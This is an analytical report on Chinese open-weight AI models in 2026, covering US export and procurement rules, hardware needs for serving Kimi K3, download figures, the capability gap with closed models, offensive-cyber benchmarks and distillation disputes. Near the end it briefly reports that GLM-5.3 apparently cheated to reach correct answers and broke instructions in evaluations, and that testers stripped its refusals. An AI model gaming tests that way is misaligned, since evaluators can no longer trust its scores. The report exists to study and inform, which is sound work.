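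The industry responded on 24 July with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 companies and organisations signed. They argued that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools as strong as attackers have. They admitted that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a normal technique. A few months earlier, the White House science office had accused mainly Chinese groups of using it on a large scale to copy American models.

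The letter does not mention China, so a company could sign it and still support restrictions aimed only at Chinese labs. Its signatories include Nvidia, Google, Meta, and two companies that host Chinese models, Fireworks and DigitalOcean, so some of them had money at stake. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* quotes the investor Bill Gurley's view that nearly everyone in the industry except Anthropic and OpenAI has a reason to prefer open models. OpenAI signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

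Military purchasing rules are narrower but already exist. On 8 June the Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies (CISTEC, *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止*, 2026). The department cannot contract directly with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 it also cannot buy goods or services that they produced or developed, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). A defence contractor would be wise to avoid Qwen, because a product built on it might count as partly developed by Alibaba. A private company with no military customers can still use it.

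It is hard to predict how a broader ban would affect release dates in China. A lab that could no longer sell to Americans would have fewer sales to protect, and so less reason to hold back the weights. But some labs release models quickly in part to get attention from American developers, which would be worth less if those developers couldn't use the model at work.

### The November rule on chips

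On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that rents Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of a more powerful chip. Suppliers also need licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule formally repealed the old AI Diffusion regulations.

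The rule could slow the training of Chinese models, but it does not restrict their use in the United States. At typical efficiency, 750 H100s would need roughly one to two years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations of China's largest known training runs. A lab that relied on large rented clusters abroad would have to find chips elsewhere or train for longer. That would delay both the model's launch and the release of its weights, but would not necessarily change the time between them.

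The rule could reduce the computing capacity that Chinese labs use to serve customers abroad. Z.ai runs its overseas service from Singapore, and data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. A lab with less capacity abroad can't serve as many customers there, so it loses fewer sales when American hosts start offering its model. This may give some labs a small reason to publish sooner.

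Beijing's response could have the opposite effect. A foreign ministry spokesman said that China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests. Two weeks after the Defense Department expanded its list in June, China restricted exports to ten American companies. The list of controlled AI technologies was still a draft when the chip rule came out, so the Commerce Ministry could easily respond by making its terms for open releases less generous.

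## Who downloads, hosts and builds on the weights

Anyone in the United States or Europe can still download a published Chinese model, but few people have the hardware to run the largest ones. Someone with a laptop can use a small Qwen model within hours of its release. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of the newest AI chips, so its direct users are mostly cloud companies, large businesses and well-funded labs.

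### From download to a working service

The table covers two models released in the summer of 2026. Most of K3's times come from people who ran it in its first week. The times for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B are estimates based on its size.

| Step | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Download at 100 megabits a second | About 70 minutes | About 35 hours |
| Download in a data centre | About a minute | 32 minutes |
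| Compress to four bits per weight | Minutes to hours | Already done |
| Start the model on machines that are ready | Minutes | 11 minutes |
| Open a service to the public | Within a day | Same day to five days |
| Light fine-tuning | Hours | 12 hours in one run |
| Build a new general-purpose model on it | Months | Months |

The data-centre times for K3 come from the cloud company Hyperstack's own test, described in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). Each of the four servers needed a full 1,561-gigabyte copy of the files, and all four downloaded at once, at about 6.5 gigabits a second each.

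After downloading a model, developers often compress it by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Qwen3.8-27B takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 at four bits, plus a little for the scaling factors that convert the four-bit numbers back to their proper range. The rounding usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

Moonshot had already compressed K3. The company says it trained the model with four-bit weights from the first stage of post-training, so K3 learned to work despite the rounding. At four bits each, 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. The model takes up more than that, partly because it also stores scaling factors and because Moonshot left the attention layers and a few other components at higher precision. One Hugging Face user explained to another that making a "4-bit" version of K3 would save no space. Cutting the weights to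 two bits would still leave about 700 gigabytes and would probably make the model noticeably worse.

Serving K3 also required new software. Most of its layers keep a fixed-size summary of the conversation and overwrite it with every token, while the others store a separate entry for each token, so a server has to manage two kinds of memory. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) says that K2.5 resembled models the SGLang program already served well, but many of the program's assumptions did not hold for K3. SGLang's developers worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to have support ready on release day. The vLLM team described its own K3 work a week before the weights came out, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

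When it launched K3, Moonshot said it was working with hosts and open-source developers to make the rollout reliable. That statement and the developers' accounts are good evidence that at least part of K3's eleven-day wait had technical causes.

Companies outside that circle benefited from the preparation too. Umans, a small host, had no deal with Moonshot and no early access, yet it offered a trial version of K3 on the day the weights appeared. It opened the service to all its customers on 1 August, five days after the release. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, its account of the launch, gives much of the credit to vLLM and SGLang. Without that software, Umans would have had to write its own or wait.

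### How many chips Kimi K3 needs

K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI's technical report. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* notes that Moonshot did not give this number at launch, which may be why other figures have circulated. As with other mixture-of-experts models, the memory K3 needs depends on its total parameter count.

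Dividing 1,561 gigabytes by the memory of one chip, and rounding up, gives the fewest chips that could hold the weights.

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed to hold the weights | Smallest working set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

The last column is higher because engineers usually split every layer of a model equally among the chips. The number of chips therefore has to divide evenly into both K3's 96 attention heads and the 7,168 numbers it uses to represent each token. Only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 do, so Hyperstack had to use 32 H100s even though 20 could hold the weights.

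Running the model also takes memory for the conversations in progress. Umans first ran K3 on sixteen B200s, which could safely handle only two coding agents at once. With four or eight agents, the memory filled up and work stopped. Dividing the model differently over the same chips made room for about ten times as much conversation. Eight B300s then produced 552 tokens a second for sixteen simultaneous requests, compared with 368 from the sixteen B200s. Umans chose sixteen B300s for its public service.

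To run K3 efficiently, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators with fast links between them. Sixty-four B300s would have about 18 terabytes of memory, nearly twelve times what the weights need, and could serve many customers at once. A company that wants K3 for a few of its own engineers can run it on one or two servers.

Older chips can also run K3. Hyperstack rented out its 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a 30-day month. That was a discounted rate for machines it can take back at any time. Hyperstack advertised K3's full context of a million tokens, but its log shows room for only about 140,000 tokens across all conversations combined.

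Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, is a middle case. It runs on eight Nvidia H200 chips or four B300s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, so a university department with one good server could use it.

A four-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B takes up 13.5 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of K3's size, and fits on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. The laptop has to read nearly all of that copy for every token, so if its memory can deliver 270 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most 20 tokens a second. Qwen4-35B-A3B is larger, at about 17.5 gigabytes in four bits, but it uses only 3 billion parameters per token. The laptop would read about a ninth as much for each token and could answer much faster.

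### Fine-tuning and building new models

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A common method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weights, the corrections to them and running averages of past corrections. A 27-billion-parameter model therefore needs 432 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H100s. K3 needs about 45 terabytes, which would take 560 H100s to hold.

Most people therefore use LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, to adjust a table of 7,168 by 7,168, which holds 51 million numbers, an engineer can train two narrow tables, one of 7,168 by 16 and one of 16 by 7,168, and add their product to the original. The narrow tables hold about 229,000 numbers in total, less than half a percent as many.

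LMSYS reported a LoRA run on K3 on the day the weights came out. Over twelve hours of reinforcement learning, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. The contest has only 30 questions, and K3 should have been able to solve most of them already, so the training may mainly have taught it to answer in the expected form or length. Still, the run shows that people with enough chips could start modifying K3 immediately.

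Building a new general-purpose model takes far longer. Moonshot made K2.6 by training the K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to vLLM. K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, so at the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, this training would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s would need nearly three months. Companies that adapt a model to a language or a trade use less data, but they still have to collect it and test the result.

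Several developers outside China have built on Chinese weights. Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national AI programme built a version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen. Cursor, an American company, used Kimi in its coding agent. These developers avoided the cost of training a model from scratch, but had to find and change any unwanted behaviour in the Chinese model.

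Other developers have copied only the design. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models, three of which copy the number of layers, the width and the arrangement of attention heads from Qwen3 models. Despite its name, the family is not based on Kimi K2. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of A.X K2 chose 64 attention heads partly because of results that Moonshot had published. South Korea's government supports this 688-billion-parameter model as part of a programme to develop its own AI. Neither choice requires another company's weights. A team that wants design ideas can work from a technical report, so a delay in the report would hurt it more than a delay in the weights.

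### What the download figures count

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNBC in August 2026 that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the site over the previous year, more than any other country's. Stan (2026) reports the figure in *Hugging Face CEO* without saying how it was calculated, and notes that Delangue's business depends on open models.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a more detailed count, which puts the Chinese share higher. It tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded the Chinese ones 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times, which makes China's share of the total about 56%. The two figures cover different periods and probably different models. The report leaves out image generators and many small specialised models,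 while Delangue seems to have meant everything on the site.

*The ATOM Report* counts any request for a model's files from Hugging Face as a download, so the number of downloads can differ greatly from the number of users. Hyperstack fetched four full copies of K3 to run one model. Automatic software tests may fetch a small model thousands of times without anyone using it. A cloud company can download a model once and serve a million customers from its own copy. The report leaves out downloads from Alibaba's ModelScope, so it probably misses a good deal of use in China.

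A single download can also be unusually valuable, like the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in.

The growth figures also need some caution. Until July 2025, Lambert and Brand used monthly data from Hugging Face for six leading developers and removed suspicious spikes. After that, they collected daily figures for all developers and did not remove spikes. Chinese models took the lead within weeks of the change. The new method may exaggerate later growth, though it applies to every country and could hardly have produced a gap of more than 400 million alone.

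Among new models on Hugging Face adapted from the tracked ones, the share with a Chinese parent rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Nearly all of those with a Chinese parent were adapted from Qwen. This count depends on uploaders naming the parent model, and it misses versions that companies keep private. On OpenRouter, Chinese models processed 72.7% of the tokens that went to leading open models in January 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% within weeks of its December release without a similar rise in downloads, because its users were reaching it through hosts.

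### Large models and small ones

About three quarters of the downloads counted in *The ATOM Report* are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. DeepSeek leads only among models above 250 billion parameters, with 47% of their downloads.

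Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric to compare large models fairly. They take a model's downloads a set number of days after release and divide them by the tenth-highest figure for models of similar size at the same age. A score above 1 means the model would make the top ten for its size. The scores below are in brackets after the download counts.

| Model | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
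|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 362,000 (5.93) | 4.4 million (20.21) | 8.1 million (7.43) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100,000 (1.64) | 1.4 million (6.43) | 10.4 million (9.55) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25,000 (0.41) | 114,000 (0.52) | 648,000 (0.59) |

All three labs released the weights on launch day, yet GLM-5 had more than twelve times as many downloads as V3.2 after three months, so prompt release doesn't guarantee adoption. American models can also do very well by this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still scored 20.31 after 180 days.

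The figures also suggest that large models get little of their use in the first two weeks. Lambert and Brand tracked six models with more than 250 billion parameters for 90 days. Each model got between 4% and 19% of its 90-day downloads in the first 14 days, compared with the 16% it would have got if downloads had been spread evenly. A lab that releases weights two weeks late may therefore lose few downloads in the long run, provided people are still interested by then.

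Even these download counts can jump for unclear reasons. V3.2 had 16 million downloads by 23 May 2026, about 25 times its total at 90 days. Many companies may have adopted it that spring, or a few automated systems may have kept fetching it.

### Use in scientific research

Published papers give a better idea of how people used a model. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models*, searched 21 million articles for the names of language models, then used a smaller language model to classify whether the researchers had used each one or only mentioned it. The classifier was right 89% of the time on labelled test passages. Dunivin found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose research used language models.

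Dunivin separates papers that use one family of models from papers that use several, since a researcher comparing many models may include one without preferring it. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the single-family papers used an open-weight family, and 60.5% of those used a Chinese one, which is about 27% of all single-family papers. OpenAI's GPT models were still the most common choice, at 44.2%.

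Much of this use is in China. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with authors at Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. The counts don't distinguish researchers who downloaded Qwen and ran it in the laboratory from those who paid to use it through an API.

Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 3,544 used Qwen, 482 used DeepSeek and 19 used Kimi. Papers appear months after the work, so few of them use the newest models. That delay probably doesn't fully explain Kimi's low count, because Moonshot, its developer, had been releasing very large open models since July 2025. The size of those models is a likely reason, as is the wide range of small Qwen models that Alibaba offers.

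### Who gains from a fast release

Hosting companies gain the most when a lab releases a very large model quickly, because they have the chips to run it and their customers want it as soon as it is out. Umans couldn't start working with K3 until the weights were public, while Moonshot's partners had been preparing for days. Large companies and government offices that can't send data to a Chinese API also gain, if they own a suitable cluster or trust a host that does.

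A wait of eleven days makes little difference to a team planning months of further training. Rakuten and Singapore's Sea-Lion team needed a good base model and an acceptable licence more than they needed to get them two weeks earlier.

Most individuals, small firms and university researchers can't run a model like K3. They could already pay Moonshot to use it on launch day, so the release of the weights helps them mainly if they want a different host or a lower price. To run a model on their own machines, they must wait for a small one, so its release date matters more to them than the flagship's. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B two days after its flagship's weights, and Qwen4-35B-A3B while Qwen4-Max was still closed.

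## How fast frontier capabilities reach open weights

When an American company launches a closed model, nobody else can run an equally good one until another lab trains a match, launches it, publishes the weights and gets them working on other people's machines. This took about six months for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, including only three days between GLM-5.2's launch and the release of its weights. Chinese labs have recently caught up faster in hacking, so holding back the weights for two weeks makes more difference there.

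### From GPT-5.2 to GLM-5.2

CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall capabilities as similar to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026 and published the weights on 16 June, 187 days after GPT-5.2's release. Nine hosts were selling the model a day later.

| Stage | Days | Share of 188 days |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up, until training ended | 177 to 184 | 94% to 98% |
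| End of training to launch | 0 to 7 | 0% to 4% |
| Launch to weights | 3 | Under 2% |
| Weights to a service on outside machines | About 1 | Under 1% |

Z.ai has not said when training ended, so the first two rows are estimates. They rely on Lambert's recollection that Chinese labs used to release a model within a week of finishing its reinforcement learning. Even if Z.ai had waited a month to release the finished model, catching up would still account for more than 80% of the time.

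If Z.ai had held the weights for two weeks after launch, it would have released them 198 days after GPT-5.2, and those two weeks would have been about 7% of the gap.

SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured the same catch-up with different tests. It combined four benchmarks of programming, web research and customer service into one score, and found that GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

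GLM-5.2 was much closer to the frontier in some subjects than in others. In CAISI's tests, it scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite command-line programs in another language, it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI keeps PortBench private so labs can't train on its tasks, which makes it the better guide for a company that wants to port its own software. Such a company would have to wait more than 187 days for an open model that matches the best closed models of late 2025 or early 2026.

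The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that Anthropic waited 114 days to give the public a Mythos-class model, if it finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. Counting from the end of training on both sides would make Chinese labs look further behind. That would compare the labs' skill more fairly, but the launch date is a better starting point for measuring how capabilities spread, because customers can't use an unreleased model.

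### Why estimates of the gap differ

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. It combines many benchmarks into one index using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. CAISI uses a similar method. On its scale, a model's odds of solving a task increase tenfold with every 400 points, so if one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points above it should solve about 91%.

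Small errors in such a score can change the estimated gap by months. Epoch gives Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025, a score of 145.05, with a plausible range from 142.80 to 146.99. OpenAI's o4-mini, released on 16 April, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, both fall within that range. Matching K2 Thinking with o4-mini gives a gap of 204 days, while matching it with Sonnet 4.5 gives 38 days. Epoch's seven-month average reduces some of this uncertainty because it covers many models, but it includes Chinese models with closed weights, so it isn't strictly a measure of open weights.

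In spring 2026, just after DeepSeek released V4, CAISI compared it with American models on nine benchmarks and reported that the gap was widening. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, trace much of V4's poor result to three of the benchmarks: PortBench, a set of hacking puzzles, and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI ran only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated the rest of the score, and it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert note that the gap on Epoch's index had stayed between roughly three and seven months since DeepSeek-R1.

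Brand and Lambert also object that both organisations test models in simple set-ups rather than in the coding tools that the labs train them to use. The two men disagree about which way this biases the results. Brand thinks the gap between the best open and closed models is smaller than Lambert thinks it is.

DeepSeek wrote that its V4 model was about three to six months behind the leading models, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the same piece, Council fellow Chris McGuire preferred an estimate of about seven months and thought the gap might be growing because American companies use AI to speed up their research.

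Kimi K3 shifted the debate in July. In Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert wrote that the gap, previously put at a disputed six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five. He relied largely on Moonshot's launch material and on leaderboards, including K3's third place on Artificial Analysis's index. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind and guessed six. He expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice, and noted that each month of delay now covers more progress than before. Semafor's *View* reported after a week of use that the early technical verdict was "kind of 'meh'" and that K3 used far more tokens than its American rivals. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models in general four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

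Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era, and argue that this time halves with each new kind of model. For reasoning models, it was 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. For agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on the team's own tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by about 30%, not by half. A trend across three eras is also a weak basis for predicting a fourth.

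A model can score higher on a benchmark without being more useful in practice. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite benchmark, and its weights came out 48 days after Fable's launch. SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic had built around it.

| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, many benchmarks | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
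| CFR, citing DeepSeek | V4 and the leading closed models | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, public and private tests | About 6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open models and the first closed models for agent work | 4.8 to 6 |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3 and the frontier, a judgement from launch results | 3 to 5 |
| thezvi | Kimi K3 and the frontier, a judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |

Four to seven months is a reasonable summary of how long frontier capabilities take to reach open weights as of mid-2026. Public benchmarks suggest a lag near the lower end of that range, while private tests and daily use suggest one near the upper end or longer.

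Comparisons from the autumn mostly cover single tests. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, weeks after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. That suggests a very short gap in command-line work, but the test is public and is weak evidence about other tasks. An autumn score on Artificial Analysis's index can extend the summer trend only if both come from the same version of the index, because the firm changes the tests and a model's score can change even when its weights have not. A rank in the index also doesn't measure the gap in months.

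### Hacking ability

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A data analyst could do some of these tasks, while others usually need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. CAISI also found the two models comparable.

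The second kind of test used simulated company networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

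Some companies' tests put GLM-5.2 much closer to the frontier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found it level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, even compared its flaw-finding with that of Mythos. These findings are compatible with the government tests, because finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack on it. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to build such attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

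Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the frontier. In the joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. It also tried to exploit 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, but never managed to run code of its own choosing. The strongest American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Lambert's estimate that K3 as a whole is three to five months behind the frontier is therefore too short for hacking.

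Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports similar results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, but K3's vulnerability research did not lead to a confirmed security impact.

GLM-5.3 then passed K3 within weeks. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had done in April. In Anthropic's version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. That difference could easily be due to chance. In an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 achieved a full control-flow hijack, which lets an attacker decide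 what a program does next, in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash achieved none.

Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models and wants more regulation. But it also reports that a separate assessment by CAISI supported ranking GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for hacking. However, Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model by then. In Z.ai's own August results, the best closed model completed more than twice as many attacks as GLM-5.3 on another test, ExploitGym.

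GLM-5.3's scores may also need closer checking than usual, because a tester who looks only at final answers could mistake cheating for skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular tested the model in October and recorded successful multistage attacks, but found in separate evaluations that the model broke instructions.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners on 7 April, and Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, 143 days later. Z.ai held the weights for two weeks after launching the model, which was about 10% of that time. This delay matters more as Chinese labs catch up faster. If they took 75 days to catch up and launch a model, the same two-week hold would be about 16% of the total time to open weights.

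These comparisons are valid only within one version of a test. CAISI's ExploitBench scores give partial credit for 16 steps towards an attack, while Anthropic's figures count only complete exploits. This is why Mythos Preview can score 57.2% in CAISI's test but succeed in only about 14% of attempts in Anthropic's. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's first assessment and 24% in the joint test with AISI, although its weights were the same. Comparing the 21.4% with K3's 32% would exaggerate K3's improvement over GLM-5.2.

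### What early weights add besides days

Other developers can start post-training a new base model as soon as its weights are public, and the gains can be large. Z.ai more than doubled its score for building exploits in about two months by giving GLM-5.2's base more post-training. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 from 16 June, so a well-funded group could have begun its own post-training 59 days before GLM-5.3 launched.

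That group would also have needed Z.ai's training tasks, its experience and many chips, and few outsiders have all three. Improving a model for one narrow purpose is easier. Lambert expected companies could train K3 to match Claude and GPT in many specialised fields, partly because he guessed that Moonshot's own post-training could be improved. An eleven-day delay in releasing the weights postpones these companies' work by the same amount.

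Published weights also allow tests that an API doesn't. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it knew that no hidden filter or unannounced update affected the results. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI finished 22 days after the weights came out and released its findings on 17 July, according to its summary (CAISI, 2026). The British and American institutes ran only a selection of tests on K3 because of the way the model was hosted.

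Testers who have a model's weights can also measure what happens when someone deliberately removes its refusals. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3, and the share of harmful requests the model refused dropped to 6%, Tom's Hardware reports. Outsiders can't run the same experiment on Claude. Releasing weights early therefore lets researchers learn more about a model sooner.

However, tests done after a release come too late to influence it. The institutes published their K3 results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. If Moonshot had released them at launch, the warning would have come a week after the first downloads.

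### The dispute over distillation

American officials and companies argue that Chinese labs catch up quickly partly through distillation, in this case training a model on the answers of a rival's model without permission. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. CFR reports that the alleged campaigns involved more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges. McGuire believes that distillation saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions of dollars or more in research costs.

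The claims about particular models are weaker. Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not answer Axios' request for comment. The White House said Moonshot built K3 by distilling Fable 5, but some experts doubt it, according to Semafor. The dates support their doubts, because Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when K3 launched, and the US government's order kept it from foreign users for 19 of them. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in post-training, perhaps through accounts in the United States, but it could not have built the whole model from them in that time.

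Lambert accepts that Chinese labs train on answers from American models, a practice called distillation, but thinks this now helps them less. The answers are most useful as worked examples early in post-training, while the strongest abilities come later, from reinforcement learning. He said one American lab used something like 20 to 40 million attempts in its final run. Ben Thompson, the technology analyst, argues that distillation matters more at this stage, because a lab can have a closed model grade the attempts. Lambert replies that paying Fable or GPT to grade millions of attempts would be extremely expensive and probably too slow.

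He also points out that researchers who train models on worked examples have not found that the strongest model makes the best teacher. He adds that if distillation explained everything, other companies could easily catch up with GLM or K3 by training on those models' answers, but none has.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation might let a lab reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. But Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so distillation could explain part of how these labs keep up, though probably not all of it. The saving also varies by subject. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model, that model nearly matched R1 in mathematics but fell nine points short on graduate-level science questions.

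The dispute matters for timing because a lab that depends on distillation can't start until it has access to the closed model, and then has to collect the model's answers and train on them. Epoch uses three months as an illustrative length for a new training run, though a lab that only repeats post-training might need less. A lab that depends on distillation would therefore always trail the frontier by at least a few months, and an American company could hold it back by selling its best model only to trusted customers. A lab that makes its own training tasks doesn't have to wait for access, and could match a closed model soon after its launch or even before it.

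GLM-5.3 is evidence that Z.ai did not depend wholly on American models for hacking ability. Only a small group of partners could use Mythos Preview, and the public version of the next model had filters against cyberattacks, so Z.ai had little chance to collect either model's answers on hacking. It still came close to Mythos Preview in less than five months, after training GLM-5.3 on its own cyber tasks. Z.ai may still have learned from weaker American models that it could buy access to. It also knew from Anthropic's announcement that this level of hacking ability was achievable, which helps a lab decide where to spend scarce computing power.

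### Time for defenders and regulators

Anthropic used the 143 days between Mythos Preview and the GLM-5.3 weights to give selected defenders a head start. These defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to Fasano and colleagues. AISI also treats the gap as time for organisations to improve their defences before anyone can download a similar model without its safeguards.

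On this view, even a few extra weeks help. If Glasswing's partners had reported a flaw on the first day, a project that took the customary 90 days to fix it would have had 53 days left to get users to install the patch before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. For a flaw reported after 30 May, the 90 days would have ended after the release. Holding the weights longer would have helped with those later flaws, provided that maintainers kept fixing them and users kept installing the patches.

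The argument against relying on this period is that most defenders never benefited from it. A hospital or small software company outside Glasswing couldn't use Mythos Preview, and for many such organisations GLM-5.3 may have been the first model of comparable ability they could use freely for security work. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise Z.ai's safeguards, also acknowledge that the model's capabilities can benefit defenders. Lambert argues in Interconnects that banning Chinese models in the United States would leave American companies with closed models that refuse some security work, while attackers elsewhere used open ones. He also thinks releasing Mythos's weights in July would have done relatively little harm, though he admits that public evidence on this is limited.

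A full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which both have open weights. An attacker can afford many attempts at those prices, and so can a company checking its own network. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the tests probably exaggerate what any of these models could do against a well-protected target.

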